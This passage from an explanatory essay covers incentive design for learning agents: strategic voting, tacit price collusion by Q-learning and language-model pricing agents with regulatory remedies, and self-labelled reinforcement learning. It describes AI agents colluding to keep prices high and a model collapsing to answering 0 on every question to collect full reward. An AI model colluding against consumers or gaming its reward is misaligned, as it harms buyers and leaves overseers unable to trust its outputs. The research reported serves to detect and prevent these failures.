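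When voters knew one another's preferences and could benefit from a false ballot, they consistently learned to cast one, often by withholding approval from their favourite. This can work under sequential proportional approval voting, one of the three rules in the study, because a ballot loses weight as its candidates win. The rule fills the seats one at a time, and a ballot counts for half once one of its candidates has won, for a third after two have won, and so on.

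Suppose seven voters elect a committee of two, with ties broken in alphabetical order. Three voters approve only A, one approves only B, and two approve only C. The seventh likes A best and B second. If it approves both, A wins the first seat with 4 votes. The seventh voter's approval of B then counts as half a vote, so B has 1.5 votes and loses the second seat to C, which has 2. If the seventh voter approves only B, A still wins the first seat, with 3 votes, and B wins the second on a tie-break after B and C get 2 votes each.

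When voters knew only their own preferences and the general distribution of preferences, they stopped casting such ballots. They settled on approving their few favourite candidates, and none could gain much by voting differently. In many settings, however, they approved far fewer candidates than would have maximised welfare. An extra approval can help a voter's third choice beat their first, so each voter has a reason to approve few candidates, even if the group would benefit from knowing which ones are widely acceptable.

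Bürgermeister and colleagues then simplified the game so that each voter chose only how many of its top candidates to approve, with a minimum of 40% of the committee size, rounded down. Across 576 experiments, the minimum raised welfare in about half and lowered it in 3%. Lower minimums never lowered welfare but brought smaller gains. The minimum had little effect under sequential Chamberlin–Courant, a rule that already rewards voters for approving very few candidates.

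The minimum is four approvals for a committee of ten but only one for a committee of three or four, where it hardly restricts anybody. Voters in the simplified game could approve only their top choices, so the game couldn't show whether they would meet the requirement by approving candidates with no chance of winning.

### How threats keep prices high

Pricing agents are harder to constrain because the same high price can result from collusion or from high costs. Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price every day, with these daily profits:

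| Seller's own price | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 3 |
| Low | 14 | 6 |

On any single day, a low price earns more whatever the rival does. But if sellers remember the previous days, each can respond to a price cut by charging low prices too. A seller that undercuts its rival gains 4 on the first day and then loses 4 on every day of the price war. With a discount factor of 0.95, a one-day price war costs it 3.8, which is too little to deter the cut, but a two-day war costs it 7.4, which is enough. The threat is credible because neither seller can gain by leaving the price war early, since charging a high price against a low one earns only 3.

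*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that Q-learners discover this strategy without communicating. After a price cut, the agents punished it for a limited period and then gradually returned to high prices. In a summary published by the World Economic Forum, *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2019), the researchers add that bigger cuts led to harsher punishment. A replication, *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), confirmed that the agents captured 70–90% of the extra profit available from collusion.

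Q-learners can do this because their estimates include future rewards. Nisan and Zerah (2026) explain in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that each agent learns to associate a price cut with a state in which price wars are likely, and avoids the cut because low profits follow.

### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers used adoption decisions made at the brands' headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

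In an earlier working paper, Assad reported that adopting the software raised stations' profit margins by 9%, but only where they had competitors. In markets with two stations, margins stayed the same if one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did. If the software had merely helped stations set better prices, lone adopters and stations without competitors should have gained too.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) also lists evidence from US rental housing, though the mechanism there may be more direct. The US Department of Justice sued the software company RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords used its program to share confidential information and align their rents (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*).

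The evidence is still limited. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *AI and collusion* (2026) reports only a few real-world studies and describes the field as young and lacking an overall consensus. According to the CPI Antitrust Chronicle (2026), no petrol-pricing cases had arisen by January 2026, although agencies in Brazil and Canada were investigating.

### The CURB penalty on retaliation

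If threats sustain high prices, a designer can try to forbid retaliation. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, do this with a penalty called CURB:

new reward = profit − λ × (distance between the agent's behaviour after a rival's price cut and its behaviour otherwise)

The distance is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If an agent normally charges a high price 90% of the time but does so only 20% of the time after a rival's price cut, the distance is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. An agent that ignores price cuts has a distance of 0 and receives no penalty.

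The program estimates these probabilities from the last 500 rounds. It counts any price below the rival's median over that period as a cut, and ignores reactions in the wrong direction, such as raising prices after a cut.

Sivachandran and Paleja measured the results with a collusion index, which is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they are at the monopoly level. For two Q-learners, the penalty weight made the following difference:

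| Penalty weight λ | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | About the same |
| 0.1 | Partly reduced |
| 0.2 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 |

With three sellers, a weight of 0.2 only partly reduced collusion, while a weight of 0.5 brought the index close to zero. The penalty also worked when sellers chose quantities instead of prices, and when neural networks replaced the Q-learners' tables.

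A theorem for two players gives a weight that is always enough to remove retaliation from the kind of collusive equilibrium described above. Giving up retaliation can cost an agent at most the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs in each round. Retaliation that is strong enough to sustain collusion also requires some minimum distance between the two behaviours. If the program identifies price cuts perfectly, the threshold is

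λ* = (payoff range)² ÷ ((1 − γ) × loss from retaliation)

where γ is the discount factor and the loss is the total discounted profit that retaliation takes from the seller that cut its price.

In the two-seller example, the payoff range is 14 − 3 = 11. If a price cut leads to permanently low prices, the loss is 76 and the threshold is about 32. If the price war lasts two days, the loss is 7.4 and the threshold is about 330. Milder retaliation is harder to detect, so the guarantee requires a larger weight.

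The threshold is never smaller than the payoff range. Sivachandran and Paleja scaled profits so that the monopoly level was 1, which makes the payoff range about 1 in their two-seller game. Their weights of 0.2 and 0.5 were therefore below the threshold, so the theorem doesn't explain why they worked.

Removing retaliation doesn't guarantee competitive prices either. Two sellers that charge the monopoly price whatever the other does never retaliate, so they pay no penalty. CURB therefore has a second component, which regularly gives each agent invented experiences of cutting its price without provoking a response. This component has no theoretical guarantee, but in the experiments, combining it with the penalty brought the collusion index close to zero. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone did almost nothing.

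A penalty on reactions could also discourage ordinary competition. When costs change, a seller that follows its rival's price down may simply be competing for customers. Sivachandran and Paleja let the designer choose what counts as a price cut, which could reduce mistaken penalties but requires knowledge of the market.

### Warnings and penalties for language models

A designer can constrain language-model agents by stating the limit in the prompt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical, patient agents kept prices above the competitive level, but collusion weakened when the agents differed. Telling agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how, pushed prices below the competitive level and close to cost.

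In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found a weaker effect from a warning, which lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. A penalty based on expected legal damages brought prices close to that level, and adding a third seller that set prices at random had the strongest effect. Because similar instructions worked so differently in the two studies, a regulator would need to test the wording on each model.

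### Platform and auction rules against collusion

Changing the market's rules can also make collusion less attractive. An online platform can display the lower-priced seller more prominently. A seller then gains more by undercutting its rival, and only a harsher or longer price war can deter it from doing so. A dynamic version of the rule also takes past prices into account.

Sivachandran and Paleja compared both versions with CURB. The collusion index was 0.07 for agents trained under the basic platform rule, 0.04 for those trained under the dynamic version, and 0.003 for those trained with CURB. But the researchers removed the platform rule before testing the agents, so the comparison shows how much competitive behaviour remained without the rule. It can't show which method keeps prices lower while the rule is in force.

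A platform must also want lower prices. *When AI Algorithms Conspire*, from the Foster School of Business, reports that a platform that prioritises revenue can help sellers keep prices high by making expensive products more visible. Showing shoppers more products can also hurt them when algorithms set the prices.

In auctions, the designer can change what the winner pays. Sivachandran and Paleja cite work by Banchio and Skrzypacz in which switching advertising auctions from first-price to second-price disrupted collusion between learning bidders. After the switch, the winner pays the highest losing bid instead of its own.

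Suppose two bidders each value an advertising slot at 10, and both have learned to bid 2. If one happens to bid 9 in a first-price auction, it wins but gains only 1. In a second-price auction it pays 2 and gains 8, so it is much more likely to learn to bid higher. Bidders can still collude in a second-price auction, even though it is strategyproof.

### Requiring vanishing swap regret

A regulator that can't change the market or the agents' rewards could restrict which algorithms sellers may use. Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed a standard for this in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024). Under their definition, a seller isn't colluding if its behavior is approximately a best response to the market it faces.

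Swap regret measures how far a seller falls short of this:

1. For each price the seller has used, take all the rounds in which it used that price.
2. Find the replacement price that would have earned the most in those rounds if the rivals' prices had stayed the same.
3. Add up the extra profit from all these replacements and divide it by the total number of rounds.

An algorithm has vanishing swap regret if this figure approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. In the two-seller example, a seller that always charges the same high price as its rival earns 10 a day but could have earned 14 by cutting its price, so its swap regret is 4. The calculation leaves out the price war that the cut would have provoked, so a seller can't use the threat of retaliation to justify a high price.

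A weaker test, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit only with what it would have earned by charging one price throughout. Some collusion passes this test. For example, suppose two sellers with no costs can charge 2, 3 or 5. The cheaper seller gets the only customer, and they split the sale if their prices are equal. The competitive price is 2, which earns each seller 1, but both instead charge 2 in odd rounds and 5 in even rounds.

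| Seller's strategy | Profit in odd rounds | Profit in even rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it actually did | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Always charge 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always charge 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Always charge 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Replace 5 with 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

No single price would have earned the seller more than it actually made, so it passes the weaker test. But charging 3 whenever it charged 5 would have earned it 0.25 more per round, which is its swap regret.

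Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that a seller can meet the swap-regret standard whatever its rivals do. One method runs a separate learner for each price, which handles the rounds in which the seller charges that price. The regulator can check the result from data on prices and sales without reading the seller's code. The number of rounds of data the regulator needs grows with the inverse square of the regret it allows, so halving the allowed regret requires four times as much data.

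The test depends on the seller's costs. If both sellers in the last example always charge 5, each earns 2.5 but could earn 3 by charging 3 instead, so both fail. But if the regulator believes each sale costs the seller 1, each seller appears to earn 2 at either price, so both pass. Hartline and colleagues found this weakness in simulations of Q-learners and recommend that regulators also investigate which costs are reasonable for the market.

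Every seller also needs to comply. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, paired a seller that had vanishing swap regret with one that drew its prices at random from a fixed distribution. If that distribution contains enough high prices, the learner does best by charging fairly high prices too. They prove that this can be an equilibrium, where neither seller would gain by changing its algorithm. Their numerical results suggest that prices can reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. The seller with the fixed distribution never reacts to its rival, so it would incur no CURB penalty.

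Nisan and Zerah identify a wider class of algorithms that don't collude. These "domination-avoiding" agents learn to stop using any action that has almost always earned less than some other action. If two such agents compete in the standard pricing model, their prices approach the competitive level. The class includes every algorithm with vanishing swap regret, and many simpler ones. It excludes agents that accept lower profit now for higher profit later, which Nisan and Zerah expect sufficiently clever agents to do.

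### The limits of banning information exchange

Some laws target the information that pricing algorithms use. According to Secretariat's *Algorithmic Pricing, Antitrust Risk, and the Role of Economic Analysis*, a New York law signed in October 2025 prohibits landlords from relying on recommendations from software that pools competitors' data. A California law on pricing algorithms took effect in January 2026.

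A broader ban that stopped agents from using rivals' prices at all could backfire. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) studied sellers that learn how demand responds to price by making small random price changes. When all sellers ignored their rivals' prices and experimented too little, prices could settle anywhere between near-competitive and near-collusive levels. Constant experimentation led to competitive prices but permanently reduced the sellers' revenue. Sellers that took their rivals' prices into account reached competitive prices without this permanent loss of revenue.

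Regulators could also try to stop algorithms from passing information to one another through their behaviour. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that this conflicts with the swap-regret standard. In a simplified version of their argument, an agent chooses among three actions for 100 rounds, and conditions change halfway through without warning.

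| Action | Payoff in each of rounds 1–50 | Payoff in each of rounds 51–100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that must have no swap regret has to take action 1 throughout the first half, because conditions might never change, and this earns it 25. It can take action 1 at most 25 times in the second half. If it took action 1 more often, replacing every action 1 with action 3 would have earned more. It has to take action 2 in the remaining 25 or more rounds. Its total is therefore at least 25, whereas no single action taken in every round would have earned more than 0.

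The agent earns the difference by changing its action as conditions change, so its choices carry valuable information about those conditions. Hartline and colleagues prove a similar result for certain games against a broad class of opponents that learn gradually. Banning all such information would therefore also rule out algorithms that learn to compete.

Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their games are worst cases and may not resemble typical markets. Their result doesn't rule out narrower restrictions. They recommend closer scrutiny of shared software suppliers and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information, and they suggest legal protection for algorithms that pass a statistical test.

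## Whether a better reward can make up for a poor voting rule

In the public goods game, the difference reward brought the group to its maximum of 90 tokens even though the pool still paid every member the same share. Two sets of results test whether a designer could similarly keep a convenient voting rule, such as a simple majority, and correct its faults by changing what each voter earns. Both use questions that have a right answer. In the first, language models learn from a majority vote among their own answers. In the second, simulated voters learn to predict an outcome from clues that interact.

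### Training a model on its own majority vote

Training a language model on mathematics problems normally requires an answer key. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues proposed a way to do without one, called test-time reinforcement learning. *CoRE* (2026) sets out the loop:

1. The model answers the same question N times. The answers vary because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
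3. Each response that ends in that answer gets a reward of 1, and every other response gets 0.
4. An update makes the rewarded responses more likely.

The voters here are N samples from one model, the voting rule is plurality, and each voter earns a reward for agreeing with the result.

This can work well, because a model that can solve a problem often gives the right answer more frequently than any single wrong one. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B this way on mathematics problems. Its average score on seven tests rose from 42.1% to 47.3%, almost the same as the 47.4% it reached when trained with the correct answers.

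Longer training can make a model worse. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained the same model on science questions, with 16 responses voting on each label. It improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, it correctly calculated that a sucrose solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the correct formula for a wheel's top speed and again answered 0. All the responses gave the same answer, so each earned the full reward of 1.

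*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) warned of this shortcut a year earlier. If every other response is 0, a response with the right answer earns nothing, so unanimous zeros are a Nash equilibrium. Unanimity on any other answer is also an equilibrium, but a model can answer 0 to every question without solving any of them.

How well the method works depends on the model. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only a model specialised in mathematics improved under majority voting without collapsing. Llama-3.2-3B failed at first, but made substantial gains when the researchers first trained it on worked solutions that included the full reasoning. Training it on the same solutions without the reasoning didn't help. Preparing the model better can therefore make the method work without changing the reward or the voting rule.

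### Why the leading answer keeps gaining

Most of these experiments use an update called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 10 of 16 responses give the answer 12 and earn a reward of 1, while the other six give 15 and earn 0. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each "12" gets +0.77 and each "15" gets −1.29. These values are the same whichever answer is correct.

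Yang and colleagues prove that, when a question has one right and one wrong answer, the expected update favours whichever answer the model is already more likely to give. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and votes with three responses, the expected update favours the wrong answer.

- In 43% of rounds, exactly one response is right. The wrong answer wins the vote, and the update makes the right answer less likely.
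- In 29% of rounds, exactly two are right. The right answer wins, and the update makes it more likely by a similar amount.
- In the remaining 28%, all three agree. Their rewards are equal, so nothing changes.

The probability of the right answer falls more often than it rises, and each fall makes another more likely. If training continues, the probability drops to zero. In a model that starts at 60%, it rises to 100% instead.

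The effect is large in open-ended image recognition, where the model isn't given a list of possible answers. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports that training on the majority answer lowered accuracy below the untrained model's on all six test sets for one model and on five of six for another. On ImageNet-A, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 32 samples fell from 61.5% to 36.6%. For the remaining questions, even a perfect checker would have no correct answer to pick.

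### How much exploration prevents a collapse

A common remedy is exploration, here meaning any term added to training that keeps the model's answers spread out. Developers usually set its strength by trial and error. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how strong it has to be.

They model training on a single question with n possible answers. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it. Exploration pulls the probability of every answer towards 1/n, and the coefficient c sets how strongly.

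Take ten possible answers, one of which has a probability of 0.3 while the other nine have about 0.078 each. The leading answer earns 0.3, and the average response earns 0.3² + 9 × 0.078², or about 0.144. The reward pushes the leading answer up in proportion to its probability times its advantage, 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.144) = 0.047. Exploration pushes it down by c × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2c. The two balance when c is about 0.23. For a leading answer with probability M, the same steps give

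c = n/(n − 1) × M × (1 − M)

This rises from 1/n when all answers are equally likely (M = 1/n) to a peak of n/(4(n − 1)) when the leading answer has half the probability (M = ½). These two values, which are 0.1 and 0.278 for ten answers, separate three regimes.

| Strength of exploration | Where training ends |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | The model commits to the answer that led at the start |
| Between 0.1 and 0.278 | The result depends on how strong the leading answer was at the start |
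| Above 0.278 | All ten answers become equally likely |

In the middle regime, stopping an answer takes the least exploration early on, while its probability is still low. A coefficient of 0.18 is enough to stop an answer that starts with a probability of 0.2, but an answer that starts at 0.3 requires more than 0.23. Once an answer has half the probability, only a coefficient above the upper boundary can displace it.

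The boundaries are higher for the majority reward. With ten answers and groups of 16, they are 0.363 and 0.766 when one answer leads and the others are equally likely. A setting that works for one reward can therefore be far too weak for another. Some popular remedies, such as raising the sampling temperature, don't count as exploration. A higher temperature makes the model's choice of words more random, which changes how fast the model collapses but not whether it does.

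With this kind of exploration, the model either collapses to its initial favourite or ends up guessing at random among all ten answers.

### A bonus for rare answers

A bonus for rare answers can leave the model between those extremes. Each response receives a bonus of −c × ln(share of the group that gave the same answer).

Suppose a model has almost collapsed, so that 15 of 16 responses agree and one differs. Before multiplying by c, the bonus is log 16, or 2.77, for the dissenting response and 0.06 for each of the others. The difference is log 15, or 2.71. The responses in the majority also earn the ordinary reward of 1, so the dissenter comes out ahead only if c × 2.71 is greater than 1. In a group of G samples, the bonus therefore needs a coefficient above

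1/log(G − 1)

which is 0.51 for groups of 8, 0.37 for groups of 16 and 0.24 for groups of 64.

The developer has to add the bonus to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group split 15 to 1, the standard deviation of the majority rewards is about 0.24, so the division widens the gap between majority and dissenter from 1 to 4.1. A bonus added afterwards isn't scaled up in this way, so it must be 4.1 times as large to reverse a collapse. It must be two to three times as large to prevent a collapse in a model whose answers are still varied.

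Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 mathematics problems, using a small model and groups of 8. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. After 200 training steps without a bonus, the model had collapsed onto one answer on 66–79% of the problems they tracked. With a bonus coefficient of 0.6, just above the threshold, it collapsed on at most 2%. Adding the same bonus after the division made no real difference, with collapse on 62–77%.

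The table shows how this affected accuracy. Pass@1 is the chance that a single response is correct, and pass@32 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 responses. The last column shows accuracy when a separate scoring model picked one answer from 32.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Accuracy after picking from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Majority reward | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
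| Majority reward with bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept many more correct answers among the samples, but a single response was much less likely to be correct than after ordinary majority training. A model that always gave its initial majority answer would be right on about 50% of these problems. Majority training brought the model close to that score by making frequent answers nearly certain, which the bonus prevented.

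The correct answers that the bonus preserves help only if something else can identify them. Even then, the scoring model did best when it picked from the untrained model's responses.

### Why exploration cannot correct a wrong majority

Hwang and Hwang prove that, in this model of training, if the reward and the exploration term treat all answers alike, training never changes the order of the answers' probabilities. No amount of tuning the exploration term would therefore have moved a right answer ahead of a wrong one that started out more probable.

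Suppose the wrong answer, 15, starts out more likely than the right answer, 12. For 12 to overtake 15, the two would first have to become equally likely. But the update changes equally likely answers by the same amount, so they would stay equal from then on. The same equations also determine earlier probabilities from current ones, so two answers that are equally likely now must always have been equally likely. An answer that starts behind can therefore get closer to the leader but never reach it.

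The theorem covers expected updates on one question at a time. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one can alter its answers to another. In a multiple-choice experiment, the leading letter changed on some questions after the model had collapsed. Such changes could correct an error by luck, but they don't make the right answer more likely to win. Reliably correcting a wrong majority requires information that separates right answers from wrong ones.

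### Labels from a different model

Another model can supply some of that information if it makes different mistakes. In Co-RL, two models answer the same question separately, and each gets a reward for matching the other's majority answer. The rule for counting votes stays the same, but a model no longer votes on its own label.

Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that the two models give the right answer. Yang and colleagues prove that both models converge on the right answer if p_A + p_B is greater than 1, and on the wrong one if it is less than 1. The proof assumes two possible answers and equal learning rates.

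For example, suppose model A is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% on the other half, while model B has the opposite strengths. If each trains on its own majority answers, each ends up right on half the questions. If they train on each other's, both end up right on all of them, because their accuracies sum to 1.1 on every question. With three votes each, the majority answer of the stronger model on each question is right 97% of the time, and the weaker model's is wrong 90% of the time. The weaker model therefore improves faster than the stronger one gets worse.

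The theorem also implies that a weaker partner can lead a better model to the wrong answer. A model that is right 60% of the time would reach the right answer by itself, but if its partner is right only 30% of the time, the sum is 0.9 and both settle on the wrong answer.

In practice, the method beat training a model on its own majority answers. Yang and colleagues paired models from different developers, trained them on mathematics, and gave one model in each pair reworded questions. The table gives average scores on seven tests.

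| Model | Untrained | Own majority | Other model's majority | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Four of the seven tests cover coding and science, which the models didn't train on, so these averages don't show that another model's labels are more accurate than an answer key.

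By the end of training, the majority answers of paired models from the same family matched 80% of the time, compared with 68% for models from different families and 60% when the questions were also reworded. Across twelve runs, pairs that agreed less tended to show larger gains over models trained on their own majority answers. Training two models takes twice the computation, but pairs still did better than the same two models trained separately with the same amount of computation.

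The weaker model in a pair can still help the stronger one. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 50.4% to 57.4% when it trained together with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which rose from 42.1% to 47.8%.

### Filtering and checking the votes

Other remedies change how the votes count. The simplest is to skip questions on which the majority is weak. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on some questions the winning answer depends on which responses the model happened to produce. If 7 of 16 responses give one answer and 6 give another, sampling again could easily reverse the result, and a filter would rightly discard the label.

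A filter can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. Suppose a designer uses only labels that get at least 12 of 16 votes. If the model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, that answer passes the filter in about 98% of rounds. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several other remedies. One of them, weighting votes by the model's confidence, has the same weakness when the model is confidently wrong.

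Zhang, Yao and colleagues base the reward on the reasoning as well as the final answer. After each step of a response, they calculate which of the competing final answers the model assigns the highest probability. A response gets a higher reward if its own answer ranks first at most steps and stays first from early on. This should lower the reward for a response whose reasoning reaches 68.4 grams but whose final answer is 0. But the calculation relies on the model's own probabilities, so a model that already answers 0 to everything would assign 0 the highest probability at every step and get a high reward.

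A small number of known correct answers can provide an independent check on the majority vote. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *TRUER* that most errors in the majority reward came from rewarding wrong answers. They used a small set of questions with known answers to train a program that corrects the reward, concentrating on cases where the majority was wrong or a minority was right. They then froze the program and used it on questions without an answer key. *Beyond Majority Vote* takes a similar approach for images. Its judge learns from labelled examples to distinguish correct answers from the model's plausible mistakes, and the reward combines the judge's score with the number of votes. Models trained this way outperformed those trained with the other test-time methods it was compared with.

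Outside information can help even when some of it is wrong. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues trained models with an answer key but replaced some correct answers with the model's most common mistake. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did about as well as with a fully correct key. Qwen models on mathematics and science still improved with 70% wrong, while others got worse once 50% were wrong.

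A survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, reaches the compatible conclusion that automatic rewards in general are more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation when they depend less on independent evidence.

### Evaluators who are mostly biased

The same problem arises when people or separate programs vote by rating an agent's behaviour. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) considers evaluators who may be truthful, sycophantic or adversarial. A sycophantic evaluator gives high ratings to behaviour that confirms what the agent already tends to do.

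If biased ratings favour the wrong action on average, an agent that learns well from them will choose that action almost every time. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that its total loss then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. More feedback doesn't help, because the errors don't average out. When most evaluators are biased, methods that estimate each one's reliability from how often they agree with the rest make matters worse, because the honest evaluators appear unreliable.

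Their remedy is to check evaluators occasionally against facts or safety rules that don't depend on anyone's opinion. After each check, an evaluator's weight changes as follows:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × error)

The error is the distance between the evaluator's rating and the result of the check, and η sets how quickly the weights change. The program then rescales the weights to add up to 1, and the agent learns from the weighted average of the ratings.

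Suppose four of five evaluators are biased and all five start with equal weight, so the ratio of the biased evaluators' total weight to the honest one's is 4. In each check, each biased evaluator has an error of 1 and the honest one has an error of 0.2. With η = 0.5, each check multiplies the ratio by e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. After ten checks, the ratio has fallen to about 0.07, and the biased evaluators together have less than 7% of the total weight.

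Ghasemi and Crowley argue that the method recovers the right behaviour even when 80% of the evaluators are adversarial. Their proof requires honest evaluators to agree more closely with the checks, on average, than biased ones do. If the bias concerns something the checks don't cover, such as whether an essay is insightful, everyone does equally well on the checks and the biased majority keeps its influence.

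### Questions that one vote cannot answer

The remedies so far all supply missing information. A voting rule can fail even when the designer knows the right answer to every question and can reward voters accordingly.

In the model by Wang and colleagues, which introduced feedback rewards for yes-or-no votes, each agent watches one factor, multiplies its value by a coefficient, and reports the result as its opinion. The group's verdict is the sign of the sum. With two factors, the verdict is therefore the sign of

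K₀ + K₁x₁ + K₂x₂

where K₁ and K₂ combine the coefficients of the agents that watch each factor, and K₀ comes from agents that always give the same opinion. Rewards can change these three numbers by changing which agents others imitate, but they can't change the form of the expression.

That form is too simple for some questions. Suppose each factor is +1 or −1, and the right answer is yes if they match and no if they differ. A group that always answers correctly would have to satisfy four conditions:

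- K₀ + K₁ + K₂ > 0
- K₀ − K₁ − K₂ > 0
- K₀ + K₁ − K₂ < 0
- K₀ − K₁ + K₂ < 0

Adding the first two inequalities gives K₀ > 0, and adding the last two gives K₀ < 0. No set of opinions can satisfy both, so no reward can produce one that does. The best possible weights would get three of the four cases right.

Splitting the voters into groups removes the obstacle. Each group takes its own vote, and a majority of the groups decides. In the example, three groups are enough. In group 1, one agent reports the first factor, one reports the second and one always says −1. In group 2, one agent reports the opposite of the first factor, one reports the opposite of the second and one always says −1. Group 3 always votes +1.

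| Factors | Right answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| −1, −1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| +1, −1 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| −1, +1 | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Group 1 detects when both factors are positive, and group 2 detects when both are negative. Neither group can answer the whole question alone, but a majority vote of the three groups can.

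### Paying only pivotal opinions

The agents still have to find such an arrangement by imitating those with higher rewards, and plain feedback doesn't lead them to it. Plain feedback rewards agents according to the final error even when no single opinion could have changed their own group's verdict. It also gives the same opinion the same reward in every group, so agents gain nothing from dividing the work between groups.

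Wang and colleagues therefore use what they call marginal feedback:

payoff = own opinion × (truth − final verdict), if |sum of opinions in own group| ≤ |own opinion|; otherwise 0

The truth and the verdict are each +1 or −1. An agent is rewarded or penalized only if the final verdict is wrong and its opinion is pivotal in its group. An opinion is pivotal if removing it, or adding a second copy of it, could change the group's verdict.

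Suppose the right answer is yes but the final verdict is no, so truth minus verdict is 2. Two of the groups voted as follows.

| | Opinions | Sum | Payoffs under feedback | Payoffs under marginal feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +2, −1.5, −1 | −0.5 | +4, −3, −2 | +4, −3, −2 |
| Group 2 | +2, −4, −3 | −5 | +4, −8, −6 | 0, 0, 0 |

In group 1, a slightly different mix of opinions would have produced the right verdict, so copying the agent that said +2 is useful for the others in the group. In group 2, copying one agent probably would not have changed the verdict.

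The researchers tested every combination of voting rule and reward on questions where the factors interact.

| | Feedback | Marginal feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One vote | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |
| Two layers | No better than guessing | High accuracy |

All four combinations worked when the factors were additive. When the factors interacted, the population needed both the second layer, which makes a correct arrangement possible, and marginal feedback, which lets agents find it.

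With about 10,000 agents in 101 groups, the population reached accuracies of 92–97% on four questions with two factors each. The boundary between yes and no was a straight line in one question, a parabola in another, a circle in a third, and a pair of crossing lines like those in the matching problem in the fourth. A single vote could also have solved the straight-line question.

Accuracy fell as more factors interacted. With six factors, the best arrangement of two layers was right only 57% of the time, while three layers reached 87% and four reached 90%. In deeper hierarchies, an agent earns a reward only if its group could also have changed the decision of the group above it, and so on at each level. Rewards become rarer, and the population learns more slowly.

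The number of groups also matters, and an intermediate number works best. With one group, the population is back to a single vote, while thousands of tiny groups each contain too few different opinions for their members to copy.

### Which faults a reward can repair

A designer can check whether any set of inputs would make the existing rule produce the right outcome. In the public goods game, the rule produces the best outcome if everyone contributes, so changing the rewards is enough. In the matching problem, a single vote never gives the right answer in all four cases, so the designer has to change the rule or what the voters can report.

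Majority training has a different fault. The vote would produce the right label if the model gave the right answer most often, but the reward comes from the vote itself, so it contains no evidence that the vote was wrong. A reward from an answer key can fix this without changing how votes are counted, and so can a partner model that makes different mistakes, if it is accurate enough.

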